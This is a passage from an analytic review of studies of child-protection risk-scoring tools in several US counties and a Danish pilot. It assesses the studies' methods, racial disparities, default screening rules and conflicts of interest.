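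Joseph Doyle had used the same method on Illinois children investigated in the 1990s and early 2000s and found nearly the opposite, that foster care lowered their later earnings and increased crime. Gross and Baron think the most likely reason is that foster care in Illinois was unusually harmful. Children stayed in care longer there than in any other state, and only two states moved children between homes more often. Michigan ranks near the middle of the states on both measures, so it is probably a better guide to an average American system today. Northampton's system could differ from both. Two other studies with similar methods found some benefits, such as gains for girls under six, but many of their estimates were too imprecise to be useful. Gross and Baron argue that both studies are also biased, because they include only cases in which investigators found enough evidence to support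 the allegation.

In Michigan, the children whose placement depended on the investigator spent an average of 19 months in care. During that time, their outcomes were no different from those of similar children who stayed at home. The benefits appeared three to five years after placement, when most of the children were back with their parents. The adults who had maltreated them were also less likely to abuse or neglect children years later. Gross and Baron conclude that the parents had probably improved, with help from the services that come with a removal.

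This timing makes the fall in referrals in Northampton harder to explain. The county hired the tool's builders in 2021, so a paper published in 2026 can include few children, if any, who were followed for five years. If referrals fell within the first year or so, that is too early for the improvement seen in Michigan. Removal alone would also be a surprising cause, because allegations in Michigan did not detectably drop while the children were away from home. An early fall would fit better with services that helped families whose children stayed at home, or with people reporting new concerns to a caseworker instead of the hotline.

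The Michigan results may not apply to the children with the highest scores. They describe children about whom investigators might disagree. In that respect, those children resemble the ones placed in Northampton only because a supervisor saw a score. But Gross and Baron excluded reports of sexual abuse, children too young for school, and children who had had another investigation in the previous year. High scores depend heavily on past referrals, so many high-scoring children would have been excluded.

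In Michigan, half of removals happen within ten days of the start of the investigation. Children spend 17 months in care on average, 60 per cent live in more than one place during that time, and 17 per cent live in at least four. Eventually, 47 per cent go back to their parents, and 34 per cent are adopted or get a new legal guardian. Test scores and later allegations do not measure the distress that removal causes children and parents.

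A rise of 6 percentage points in the removal rate among 475 high-risk children would mean about 29 extra removals. If Michigan's figures applied, about 14 of those children would eventually return to their parents, 10 would get new parents or guardians, and about four of the 29 would avoid a later allegation. On safety alone, the extra removals would be hard to justify unless those four would otherwise have suffered serious harm. The justification would have to come largely from gains at school, which were large in Michigan, but nobody has yet shown such gains for children removed because of a score.

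## A western US county where only morning meetings saw the score

Decision teams in another large county in the western United States met in the morning and in the afternoon, but their case-management software could display the risk score only in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this unplanned difference to estimate the score's effect, as a partial substitute for the random assignment in the randomised trials. They had 129,479 records, one for each child on each referral, from October 2020 to September 2023.

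They report that teams that saw the score screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the families they screened in to the less intrusive of two tracks. They found no effect on higher-risk referrals and say the effects faded with time. Their tables give some support to the first finding but little to the others. The county's records also do not reliably show which session handled a referral before it adopted the tool, which undermines the whole comparison.

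### Two ways to be screened in

Each team had a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who met for an hour to discuss up to four referrals. If they screened a referral in, they also chose a track. On the formal track, called High Risk Assessment, a caseworker had to decide whether the allegation was true. A parent found responsible usually went on a state register, which can bar people from certain jobs. On the informal track, called Family Assessment Response, a caseworker still met the child and the family but did not have to decide whether the allegation was true. If a team had sent Daniel's family to the informal track, his mother would have had a visit without the risk of going on the register.

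State rules required the formal track for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. Overall, teams screened in 42 per cent of the children and sent slightly more than half of those to the informal track. Some evidence suggests that such a track is safe. Keo examined 15.7 million reports from 2004 to 2019, as states introduced a second track at different times, and found no rise, on average, in re-referrals within three years.

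The tool went live on 16 December 2021. Along with the usual score, it showed a colour from green to red and one of five risk categories from "very low" to "very high". The county never told teams which track to choose for each category, and the model predicts placement, not tracks. Haim and Vaithianathan therefore judge agreement by whether high-risk children tended to get the formal track and low-risk children the informal one. By this standard, a team disagrees with the score when it sends a high-scoring family with a long history and a mild new allegation to the informal track, even if that is the right choice.

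### A comparison with two missing numbers

Morning and afternoon teams might have differed even without the score. The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Here are four invented numbers for the percentage of low-risk referrals screened in:

| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning teams | 46 | 40 | −6 |
| Afternoon teams | 42 | 40 | −2 |

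(40 − 46) − (40 − 42) = −4

The afternoon teams never had the score, so their fall of 2 points must have some other cause, such as a change in policy. The method assumes that, without the tool, the morning rate would also have fallen by 2 points. If so, the score accounts for the other 4 points of the morning fall. Comparing the two sessions only after the launch would miss this effect, because both rates were then 40 per cent.

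In the real county, only the numbers after the launch are known. Morning teams screened in 48 per cent of children at all risk levels and afternoon teams 37 per cent, a gap of 11 points. The score lowered the morning rate by 4 points if the gap was 15 points before the launch, but raised it by 4 if the gap was 7. Haim and Vaithianathan give difference-in-differences as their method in the abstract, and they presented the paper with the same abstract at a conference in July 2026. But in their section on limitations they write that unreliable timestamps made such an estimator "impossible to implement".

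The researchers used regressions to compare referrals for which teams used the score, or could have used it, with other referrals. The fullest versions adjust for the supervisor, the date, the allegation, the type of reporter and the child's race. Many records had no usable list of who attended the meeting, so the regressions on screening and tracks cover between 6,845 and about 22,800 records, far fewer than the 130,000 in the abstract.

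### What the tables support

The intention-to-treat estimates, based on whether the score was available, are more trustworthy than those based on whether a team used it. With all the adjustments, making the score available changed decisions by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Risk category | Screened in | Formal track | Informal track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | +1.2 | −4.9 |
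| Low | −4.0 | +2.5 | −6.5 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| High | +4.8 | +7.1 | −2.6 |
| Very high | +1.6 | +3.0 | −1.6 |

The margins of error are roughly 2 to 5 points, so several of these changes could be due to chance. Teams with the score seem to have screened in slightly fewer low-risk children, but most of the children they no longer screened in would have gone to the informal track, so use of that less intrusive option fell. The clearest change is the 7-point rise in formal investigations of high-risk children, although Haim and Vaithianathan report no effect on that group.

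The claim about the informal track seems to come from comparing referrals where teams used the score with those where they did not. Teams sent 5 per cent of low-risk children to a formal investigation when they used the score and 21 per cent when they did not. The share sent to the informal track was similar, at 39 per cent with the score and 37 per cent without it. Adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the kind of referral reduces the 16-point difference in formal investigations to about 1 point, and the informal share is then 8 points lower with the score. Most of the 16-point difference was therefore probably due to which referrals teams used the score for, not to the score itself.

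The two analyses also differ on whether track assignments came to match predicted risk more closely. When the score was available, formal investigations rose most among high-risk children, a modest improvement in the match. But when teams used the score, formal investigations rose by 6 percentage points among very-low-risk children and by less than 1 percentage point among very-high-risk children.

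The score appears to raise or lower the share of children screened in, depending on which records are included. Across all 12,243 records from after the launch that could be assigned to a session, teams screened in 46 per cent of children when they used the score and 39 per cent when they did not. In the 6,845 records used for the regressions, the figures are 45 per cent with the score and 52 per cent without it. The records left out may include many referrals that a supervisor decided alone on a busy day, with no meeting and so no list of participants.

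Haim and Vaithianathan also report that use of the score reduced re-referrals within 720 days by 3.2 percentage points. But their referral data end less than 720 days after the tool launched. Unless they had later records of outcomes, they could not have followed any child referred after the launch for the full period, though they could have followed many of those referred earlier. That alone would make re-referrals look rarer when teams had the score. Over 75 days, when nearly every child could still be followed, the difference was 0.2 percentage points and not statistically significant.

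The colours allow a second test, separate from the comparison of mornings with afternoons. Children just below and just above the line between orange and red have almost the same predicted risk, so a jump in decisions at that line suggests that the colour itself influenced teams. Haim and Vaithianathan found that both screening in and formal investigation rose there. They found no effect at most of the other lines, and screening in unexpectedly fell at the line between very low and low risk. A rise at only one of the four lines is weak evidence. It would be stronger if the rise were absent among afternoon referrals, whose colours nobody could see.

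They also argue that a rule based on the score would have performed better than staff, because the score predicted placement within two years and the teams' decisions did not. But later placement is a poor test of the teams' decisions. When the score was unavailable, teams screened in about 46 per cent of very-low-risk children but only 34 per cent of very-high-risk children. One possible reason is that 14 per cent of the records concern families who already had an open case, and, as in Douglas County, teams may have left new concerns to the caseworker already involved. Some of those children will later be placed even though the team screened them out.

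### How alike were mornings and afternoons?

Morning teams dealt largely with calls from the previous afternoon and evening, and afternoon teams with calls from the same morning. The average score was 11 in both sessions. Medical staff made 15 per cent of the referrals reviewed in the morning and 18 per cent of those reviewed in the afternoon. The share of children recorded as Black was 19 per cent in the morning and 21 per cent in the afternoon. These recorded differences are far too small to explain an 11-point gap in screening. The score is unlikely to explain the gap either, because the adjusted estimates are only a few points and mostly negative for low-risk children. The sessions probably also differed in something that was poorly recorded, such as how serious the allegations were or who attended.

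On quieter days, staff could also move a referral to an afternoon team or a team the next day if the first team had no time to discuss it. This could remove the score from a morning referral or add one to an afternoon referral. Nothing suggests that anyone moved referrals to see or avoid a score. But if long discussions pushed particular kinds of referral into the next session, the two groups would differ for reasons unrelated to the tool.

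The teams were not randomly assigned either. Caseworkers and supervisors signed up for sessions that suited their schedules, and people with young children or heavy court duties may have favoured one half of the day. Adjusting for the lead supervisor helps if the same person led sessions with and without the score, but it doesn't account for differences between the caseworkers.

Staff who attended both kinds of meeting could apply what they learnt from the scores in meetings without them, as staff could in Douglas County. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that people learnt much from a few encounters with the tool over a short period. But the data cover 20 months after the launch. A caseworker who attended three meetings a month, half of them in the morning, with four scored referrals at each, would have seen about 120 scores in that time. Their doubt is also hard to reconcile with their suggestion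 that the effects faded because staff had absorbed the tool's predictions.

### Why an effect might fade

Haim and Vaithianathan say the effects were concentrated in the first months, but they publish no separate estimates for earlier and later periods. They also write in one place that the effects "could be subsiding" and in another that they "subsided". Whether the effects faded, and by how much, is therefore unknown. A large estimate from a few early months could also have been due to chance.

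If the fading was real, the simplest explanation is that teams lost interest. Recorded use of the tool rose over time, but opening it may have become a routine step that no longer affected anyone's thinking. Alternatively, staff may have learnt which families score high and begun to use that knowledge in afternoon meetings too. Haim and Vaithianathan also suggest that the predictions became less accurate as families and reporters changed their behaviour after the pandemic.

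The gap between the sessions could close because morning teams start to ignore the score or because afternoon teams learn from it. Suppose that teams screen in 44 per cent of low-risk referrals without the score and 40 per cent with it. The morning rate would rise to 44 per cent in the first case, and the afternoon rate would fall to 40 per cent in the second. The county also has scores for the afternoon referrals, although nobody saw them at the time, so researchers could follow each session's rate at a fixed level of risk. A change in policy could move both rates, so researchers could also check how new staff decide. If learning closed the gap, a team of newcomers should still decide differently when it sees the score. If the whole office had come to treat the score as a formality, newcomers would probably do the same.

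Meeting notes would show whether teams still gave the score as a reason or merely recorded it. Researchers could test the third explanation by calculating the model's accuracy for each quarter, using the same follow-up period. The answer matters to the county because the tool was worth buying if staff learned from it and no longer need to look at it, but not if they simply ignore it.

### Is this the county with the hospital records?

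Haim and Vaithianathan say only that their county is in the West, but its teams are called RED teams, which are part of Colorado's two-track system, according to the state's General Assembly. The county's tracks also have the same names as those in the AEA RCT Registry entry for the trial by Grimon and Mills. Both papers describe a large county and a model with an area under the curve of 0.76, and the years they cover overlap.

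They are still almost certainly different counties. Teams in Grimon and Mills's trial met only in the morning and had scores for some families from November 2020, more than a year before the tool's launch in the other county. They screened in 30 per cent of children, compared with 42 per cent there, and 3.6 per cent of the children were Black, compared with 17 per cent. The two studies probably have few if any families in common, so the fall in harm that Grimon and Mills found in hospital records is evidence about only one county. It cannot replace the missing evidence on children's health in the county with both morning and afternoon meetings.

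The two tools are much less independent. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a model with 460 predictors and 221,519 rows of training data, the same numbers as the Douglas County tool. If these models share a flaw, such as too much weight on old referrals, it could go undetected in studies across several counties.

### When developers evaluate their own tools

Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that built Allegheny County's tool and co-directed the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Developers know the data better than outsiders and can often get access that others cannot. Their reputations, and sometimes future contracts, also depend on the results.

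The conflict of interest does not seem to have inflated the study's effects, which its authors call modest, but it may have influenced how they interpret them. They write in their discussion that the tool is associated with fewer investigations and fewer later referrals. Yet in one of their own comparisons, teams investigated more children when they used the score, and 56 per cent of the children were referred again, against 51 per cent when teams did not use it. Neither comparison shows cause and effect, but a sceptical outsider would probably have given them equal prominence.

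Developers' roles have varied in the other evaluations. Outsiders ran the Douglas County trial. The registry entry for the Grimon and Mills trial at first listed a co-investigator from Auckland University of Technology, where the developers' centre is based, but no longer did by September 2022. In Allegheny County, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford carried out an outside evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), while Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein are co-authors of Rittenhouse (2026), a study of the same tool's effect on racial disparities.

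Vaithianathan has herself argued for independent evaluation, saying it makes researchers and agencies agree at the start on what would count as success. Outside researchers could now repeat the analysis for this county after deciding in advance which records to include, since that choice was enough to reverse the overall result.

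## Allegheny County, Pennsylvania: wrong scores and a default to investigate

On 1 August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, launched the first automated risk score in American child protection. Outside researchers have studied it repeatedly, but nobody has run a randomised trial there, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince considered one infeasible. The evidence comes from comparisons of the years before and after the launch, and from a software fault that showed some staff the wrong scores. Allegheny is also a good place to study a default, because a high enough score has always meant an investigation unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

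### A default that supervisors can override

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool affects only referrals that staff may decline to investigate. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every referral that alleges abuse as state law defines it, about a fifth of the total. The others, mostly about neglect, go to a call screener, who takes 25 to 35 minutes to hear the caller and write a report. The screener can look up the household in a database that combines child protection records with those of the courts, the jail and other county services. The tool then shows one number for the whole referral, the highest score of any child, and the screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor.

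The first version used two models, one to predict placement and one to predict re-referral, and displayed the higher score. If the placement score was 18 or more, the screener saw a "mandatory screen-in" notice, although a supervisor could still close the referral. In November 2018 the county switched to a LASSO model, the method also used in Douglas County. Later versions predict only placement. The county updated the model in January 2019, when the available data changed, and introduced a third version that July.

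The new model came with two defaults. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, as of April 2024 the default is to investigate if the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, and to close the referral if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. In the first case the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and in the second a "low-risk protocol" notice. Closing a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's approval, but investigating a low-risk one does not, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024). If Daniel's household scored 15 here too, neither default would apply.

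Supervisors often override the default to investigate, though less than they used to. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff screened in 66 per cent of the referrals marked mandatory up to the end of 2017. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) found in their second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, that staff screened in 82 per cent of the children under the high-risk protocol in the year from October 2019. Before the county had any tool, staff investigated 51 per cent of the children who would have had scores high enough for that protocol.

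### Thirty months of faulty scores

From the launch until February 2019, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros. If the tool missed the two earlier referrals about Daniel's mother, for example, it might have shown an 11 instead of a 15. The screener would not have known about the fault, but could still have opened the family's file and found both referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, and most errors were small. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that when the displayed score was wrong, it was most often too low, which made the family look safer than it was.

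De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural experiment. They took referrals up to December 2017 and compared the displayed scores with the scores the model should have produced. They left out referrals that staff had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802. If screeners had simply followed the display, referrals with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever the correct score was. The results were very different:

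| Referrals | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |
| All those marked mandatory | 66% |
| Those wrongly marked mandatory | 57% |
| All those that should have been marked mandatory | 71% |

For referrals that should have been mandatory, the share was about the same whatever the display showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

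Screeners could get these cases right without suspecting a fault, because they had heard the caller and could read the records that the tool had miscounted. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the inputs might have helped staff spot the fault, but it might also have persuaded them that they did not need to look at the records themselves.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can recognise when a score is wrong and override it. The data support a weaker claim, that screeners based their decisions partly on something other than the score. A screener who never looked at the score would also investigate families with long histories more often, and would seem to be correcting the score's errors.

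De-Arteaga and colleagues infer that staff used the score because decisions changed after the launch. Screeners investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after, but chose more high-scoring ones. Among referrals that should have been mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The notice cannot fully explain this rise, because staff investigated these referrals at about the same rate when the fault hid the notice. Perhaps screeners had learnt which kinds of family score high. A policy change may also have contributed, although De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of none at the time. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that the county stopped requiring a preliminary home visit when the youngest child was aged 4 to 6, and suggest that staff may have fully investigated some of these families instead.

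Staff were much worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova compared referrals with the same displayed score and similar recorded facts. Compared with when the score was correct, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when it was too low, but only 4 points less likely when it was too high. A screener can easily find an earlier referral that the tool missed, but probably has more trouble noticing that a family's file contains too little to justify a high score. Caution may also explain some of the difference, since staff in Douglas County seemed more afraid of missing a child in danger than of making a needless visit.

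The study covers only one kind of error, in which a fault made the tool misread records that the screener could read correctly. A model with perfect data also makes mistakes, because many families with a score of 19 are safe and some with a 3 are not. To correct those mistakes, a screener has to know something relevant that is not in the records. The study cannot show how often screeners have such knowledge.

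### New staff and long-serving staff

Staff who have never done the job without a score might depend on it more. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven of the screeners had worked regularly both before and after the launch, 16 had joined after it, and 49 were temporary or occasional staff. Among otherwise similar referrals, each additional point on the displayed score was associated with an increase in the chance of an investigation of 0.8 percentage points for long-serving staff and 1.1 percentage points for newer staff.

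Newer staff also investigated a smaller share of referrals overall, and the gap was widest for low-scoring referrals. The coefficients imply that a newer screener was about 10 percentage points less likely than a long-serving one to investigate at a score of 1, but only about 4 points less likely at a score of 20.

The difference in how closely the two groups followed the score is small and only just statistically significant. It may also be partly due to timing. After the county fixed the fault, each point on the score went with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, compared with 0.6 before. Newer staff probably did more of their work in the later period, because some joined well after the launch. If the share of their referrals that came after the repair was about 23 percentage points larger than for long-serving staff, that alone would produce the whole difference:

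0.31 / (1.89 − 0.57) ≈ 0.23

A smaller imbalance would explain part of it. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex referrals to experienced staff, although the two groups' referrals had nearly the same average score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff could compensate for the faulty scores because they had learnt the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign of this. Among referrals without a mandatory notice, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points for long-serving staff and 15 for newer staff. Access to the family's file seems to have mattered more than having worked without the tool.

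### Has the racial gap narrowed?

Black people make up about 13 per cent of the county's population, but about half of its referrals involve a Black child. Staff also investigate a larger share of those referrals than of referrals involving white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared investigation rates before the launch with those up to the end of 2017. The rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and they concluded that the tool had not significantly changed the disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues, using more than 100,000 referrals from 2010 to September 2019, found that the gap fell by 3.3 percentage points, or about 30 per cent.

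Both results point to a narrower gap, so they are closer than they sound. De-Arteaga and colleagues had far fewer referrals, so chance alone could move the gap by about 3 points, but the choice of years before the launch probably matters more. The table shows the unadjusted difference, in percentage points, between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The first row comes from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, the second from the 2019 evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, the third from Rittenhouse and colleagues, and the last from the 2023 evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince.

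| Before the tool | With the tool | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 to July 2016 | August 2016 to May 2018 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| January 2015 to July 2016 | December 2016 to May 2018 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| January 2010 to July 2016 | August 2016 to September 2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| January 2015 to July 2016 | October 2019 to October 2020 | 6.7 | 13.5 |

The researchers excluded different referrals, so the levels are not strictly comparable. But the first three rows all show a gap of about 7 to 8 points in the tool's early years, and they differ mainly in the size of the earlier gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues include five earlier years, which seem to have had a wider gap. They note that the gap was already below its earlier average in the last quarter before the launch, so their quarterly chart appears to show no effect afterwards. They attribute the dip to noise and see no consistent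 trend before the launch. Their yearly figures show the gap falling when the tool was introduced and then growing again.

The evidence is stronger for children with similar scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, the racial gap in investigation rates fell by 6.0 points from 9.2, and the drop lasted. This was probably because the default pushed staff to investigate nearly every family with such a score. The gap narrowed largely because staff investigated more white families, not fewer Black ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that investigation rates rose for both races among referrals that qualified for the default, and slightly more for white children.

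The same default can widen the overall gap, which may explain the last row of the table. Under the first version of the tool, 32.5 per cent of referred Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children scored high enough for the default, according to Stapleton and colleagues. The share of high-scoring children whom staff investigated later rose by 31 percentage points. If it rose equally for both races, this would add

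(0.325 − 0.208) × 31 ≈ 3.6

points to the overall gap, more than half of the 6.8 points by which it grew. When Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared children in the same risk category and adjusted for other differences, the gap narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 points. The county's summary reports this as a 32 per cent reduction. It is a fair description of how staff treat similar children, but a Black child's chance of an investigation, relative to a white child's, still went up. Whether that is unjust depends on whether a score of 18 means the same danger for both.

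Scores can also mislead researchers who compare children of different races. During the fault, the displayed scores of Black children were more often too low, and those of white children more often too high. Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same displayed score. The difference almost disappeared after they accounted for the errors.

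Rittenhouse and colleagues also studied removals within three months. Before the launch, a referral about a Black child was 3.7 percentage points more likely to end in a removal. This gap shrank by 1.9 points after the launch. As a check, they subtracted the change in the gap among compulsory abuse referrals, which the score does not directly influence. This left a fall of 1.7 points, about half of the earlier gap, but it was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

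That fall is too large for the change in screening to explain. About 9 per cent of the optional referrals that staff investigated led to a removal within three months, so a 3.3-point change in the investigation gap would change the removal gap by only about 0.3 points. The effect might be twice that if the newly investigated white families were at especially high risk. The rest of the fall would have to come from investigators and judges, who do not see the score, or from something unrelated to the tool. The 73 per cent reduction in the county's summary comes from a 2023 draft of the paper. Two of the paper's three authors disclose that they built the tool.

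### What the score alone would have done

In a 2022 paper, Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff had reduced the racial gap that a fully automatic rule would have produced. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton and colleagues repeated the analysis in April 2022. If the agency had investigated every child whom the tool classed as high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff who saw the score investigated 50.2 per cent of Black children and 43.1 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. The original data gave similar gaps of 20 and 9 points.

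Under the automatic rule, though, 58 per cent of all the children would have been investigated, while staff investigated about 47 per cent of the Black and white children. A fairer comparison would use the same number of investigations for both. If the rule had covered only the children with a mandatory notice, about 26 per cent of the total, the gap would have been 11.7 points. A cut-off between these two versions of the rule, set to match the number of investigations by staff, would probably have given a gap of 15 or 16 points, still about twice the gap that staff produced.

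Stapleton and colleagues say that workers reduced the algorithm's disparity. Staff may simply have gone on deciding much as they had before the tool existed, when the gap was 7.8 points, rather than spotting biased scores and correcting them. Either way, keeping people in charge prevented a wider gap, as it probably did in Colorado, judging by estimates of an algorithm-only rule.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a good reason not to treat 17.9 points as the effect of the tool, but the comparison still helps us judge how far staff should defer to the score.

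The new data also reversed the comparison between the automatic rule and staff. In the original analysis, the rule was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate, and the early Allegheny data do not show whether staff with the score did better than the score alone.

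### Were the right children investigated?

The first Stanford evaluation, published in March 2019, covered about 31,000 children from before the tool and 34,000 from its first 18 months of full use. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, such as services, or if somebody referred the child again within 60 days. After adjustment for the kinds of family involved, the accurate share rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent, or about 24 more children a month. The improvement partly faded over time. Among children whom staff screened out, the share with no new referral within 60 days fell from 84.7 to 83.5 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

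Almost all of the improvement went to white children. The accurate share rose by 6.5 percentage points for white children and did not change for Black children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that there were "no large or consistent differences" by race across their outcomes. The differences may not have been consistent, but a 6.5-point gap is large, and the margins of error, each just under 3 points, are too small to explain it.

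The second evaluation, from March 2023, is harder to interpret. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared referrals from late October 2019 to early October 2020 with those from before August 2016. They also tracked compulsory abuse referrals, on the reasoning that a similar change in both groups probably had some other cause. The adjusted changes were:

| Outcome after an investigation | Optional referrals | Compulsory abuse referrals |
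|---|---|---|
| Agency provides services | −8 points (a fall of 20%) | −3.8 points (18%) |
| Removal within 180 days | −2.7 points (33%) | −1.5 points (33%) |
| Re-referral within 180 days | −1.2 points (4%) | no significant fall |

Services and removals fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, so there is little reason to credit the tool with either change. The small fall in re-referrals was the only change specific to the referrals that the tool affects, and it appears only after statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, the share of investigated children with a re-referral rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

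COVID-19 adds more doubt. The evaluators included a variable for referrals received after 15 March 2020, but even a child referred on the first day of the study period was still within the 180-day follow-up in late April 2020, after schools had closed. The comparison with abuse referrals helps, since the closures should have reduced later reports about those children too, but it can't remove the problem if teachers notice neglect more often than abuse. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince themselves urge caution and conclude only that the tool and the policies around it brought modest improvements.

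Their unadjusted figures also show that, under the default, the share of high-scoring children whom staff investigated rose by three-fifths. Before the tool, 9.7 per cent of all high-scoring children, investigated or not, were removed within 180 days. Afterwards, 8.2 per cent were. Among high-scoring children in the compulsory group, the figure fell from 9.2 to 8.2 per cent. So the default brought many more investigations but no visible increase in removals, unlike the score in Northampton County. Perhaps the extra investigations helped families keep their children, or staff found little that required action in most of them.

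Rittenhouse and colleagues see the tool as an improvement for both races. They call a decision a false negative if staff close a referral and a child enters foster care within six months, and a false positive if staff investigate and no child does. False negatives fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children, and false positives fell by 4 per cent for both. At high scores, false negatives fell and false positives rose, which would happen almost automatically when staff investigate more families. The results at low and medium scores are better evidence, because staff carried out fewer investigations that ended without a placement and missed placements did not become more common.

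All these outcomes come from the agency's own records. None of the evaluations counts injuries or deaths, so they cannot show whether the tool made children safer. The earlier study of hospital visits in Pittsburgh found that the score correlates with injuries, but not that using it prevents them.

### The line between 17 and 18

The default offers a better way to measure the effect of investigations. Only families scoring 18 or more come under the high-risk protocol, so researchers could compare families just above and just below that cutoff, as Haim and Vaithianathan did with the colours in the western county. Dividing the difference in later harm between the two groups by the difference in the share investigated would then give the effect of an investigation, much as Gross and Baron estimated the effect of placement.

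Suppose staff investigate 55 per cent of families just below the line and 80 per cent of those just above it, and the share of children with a later injury is 3.0 per cent just below the line and 2.5 per cent just above it. Dividing the 0.5-point fall in injuries by the 25-point rise in investigations gives 0.02, so an investigation would prevent an injury for 2 in every 100 children. This estimate would apply to families whom staff investigate only because the score crossed the line, the group that matters for setting a default. The families on both sides of the line would come from the same months, so the pandemic and changes in policy would affect them alike.

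Rittenhouse and colleagues mention that Lacey and colleagues were studying the effects of investigations at this line in 2024. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that screeners sometimes reran the tool with slightly different data to learn how it worked. If any screeners did this to move a referral across the line, the families on either side would no longer be alike, which could interfere with such a study. An unusual number of 17s or 18s would be a warning sign.

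### Poverty, disability and secrecy

The objection that such models confuse poverty with danger applies here too. The first version of the tool used records of public welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services, and a parent who pays privately for therapy or addiction treatment may not appear in them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among referrals that qualified for the default, staff investigated families from rich and poor neighbourhoods at similar rates. This suggests that staff do not add a bias of their own, but the objection is about who gets a high score.

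The objection about disability is similar, since a parent with a mental illness may appear in the records because they sought treatment. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining the tool over concerns that it could discriminate against families with disabilities. The department does not appear to have announced a finding or an end to the inquiry since. The county defends the tool by citing studies of racial disparities, which do not address disability. Researchers could test this objection by using hospital records instead of placements to check whether high-scoring parents with behavioural health records harm their children as often as other high-scoring parents.

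According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), the county had the researchers Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill review the tool for ethical problems before the launch. The county also told researchers about the wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues praise it for doing so. It answers critics by saying that staff keep the final decision. This answer is weaker for high scores, because staff then see a notice instead of a number and need approval to disagree.

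The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that screeners interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues did not know which records the tool used or how much each one counted. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The county plans better training and feedback on overrides, and is considering showing several scores for different outcomes.

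Some of the same researchers held seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and administrators, most of whom viewed such tools negatively. The county replies that their concerns do not appear justified, and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. That reasonably answers a participant who thinks the tool widens every gap, but not those who wanted families to have a say in how the county uses such tools, or who would rather the county gave the money to families.

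Investigators do not see the score, so it cannot directly influence a removal. But because it is hidden, a parent whose child is removed has little chance of finding out whether a wrong score started the investigation. Wrong scores could have started investigations of some families during the thirty months of the fault.

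## Denmark: social workers who rated risk before and after seeing a score

In a Danish pilot, thirteen caseworkers in two municipalities rated the risk to the child in 208 referrals, saw a computed score, and rated the risk again. The score changed their ratings only marginally, according to *Developing a statistical model for assessment of referrals of children at risk* (*Child Abuse Review*, 2022). An audit later found serious faults in the score, so it may have been a good thing that the caseworkers changed their ratings so little.

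### The pilot in Silkeborg and Hjørring

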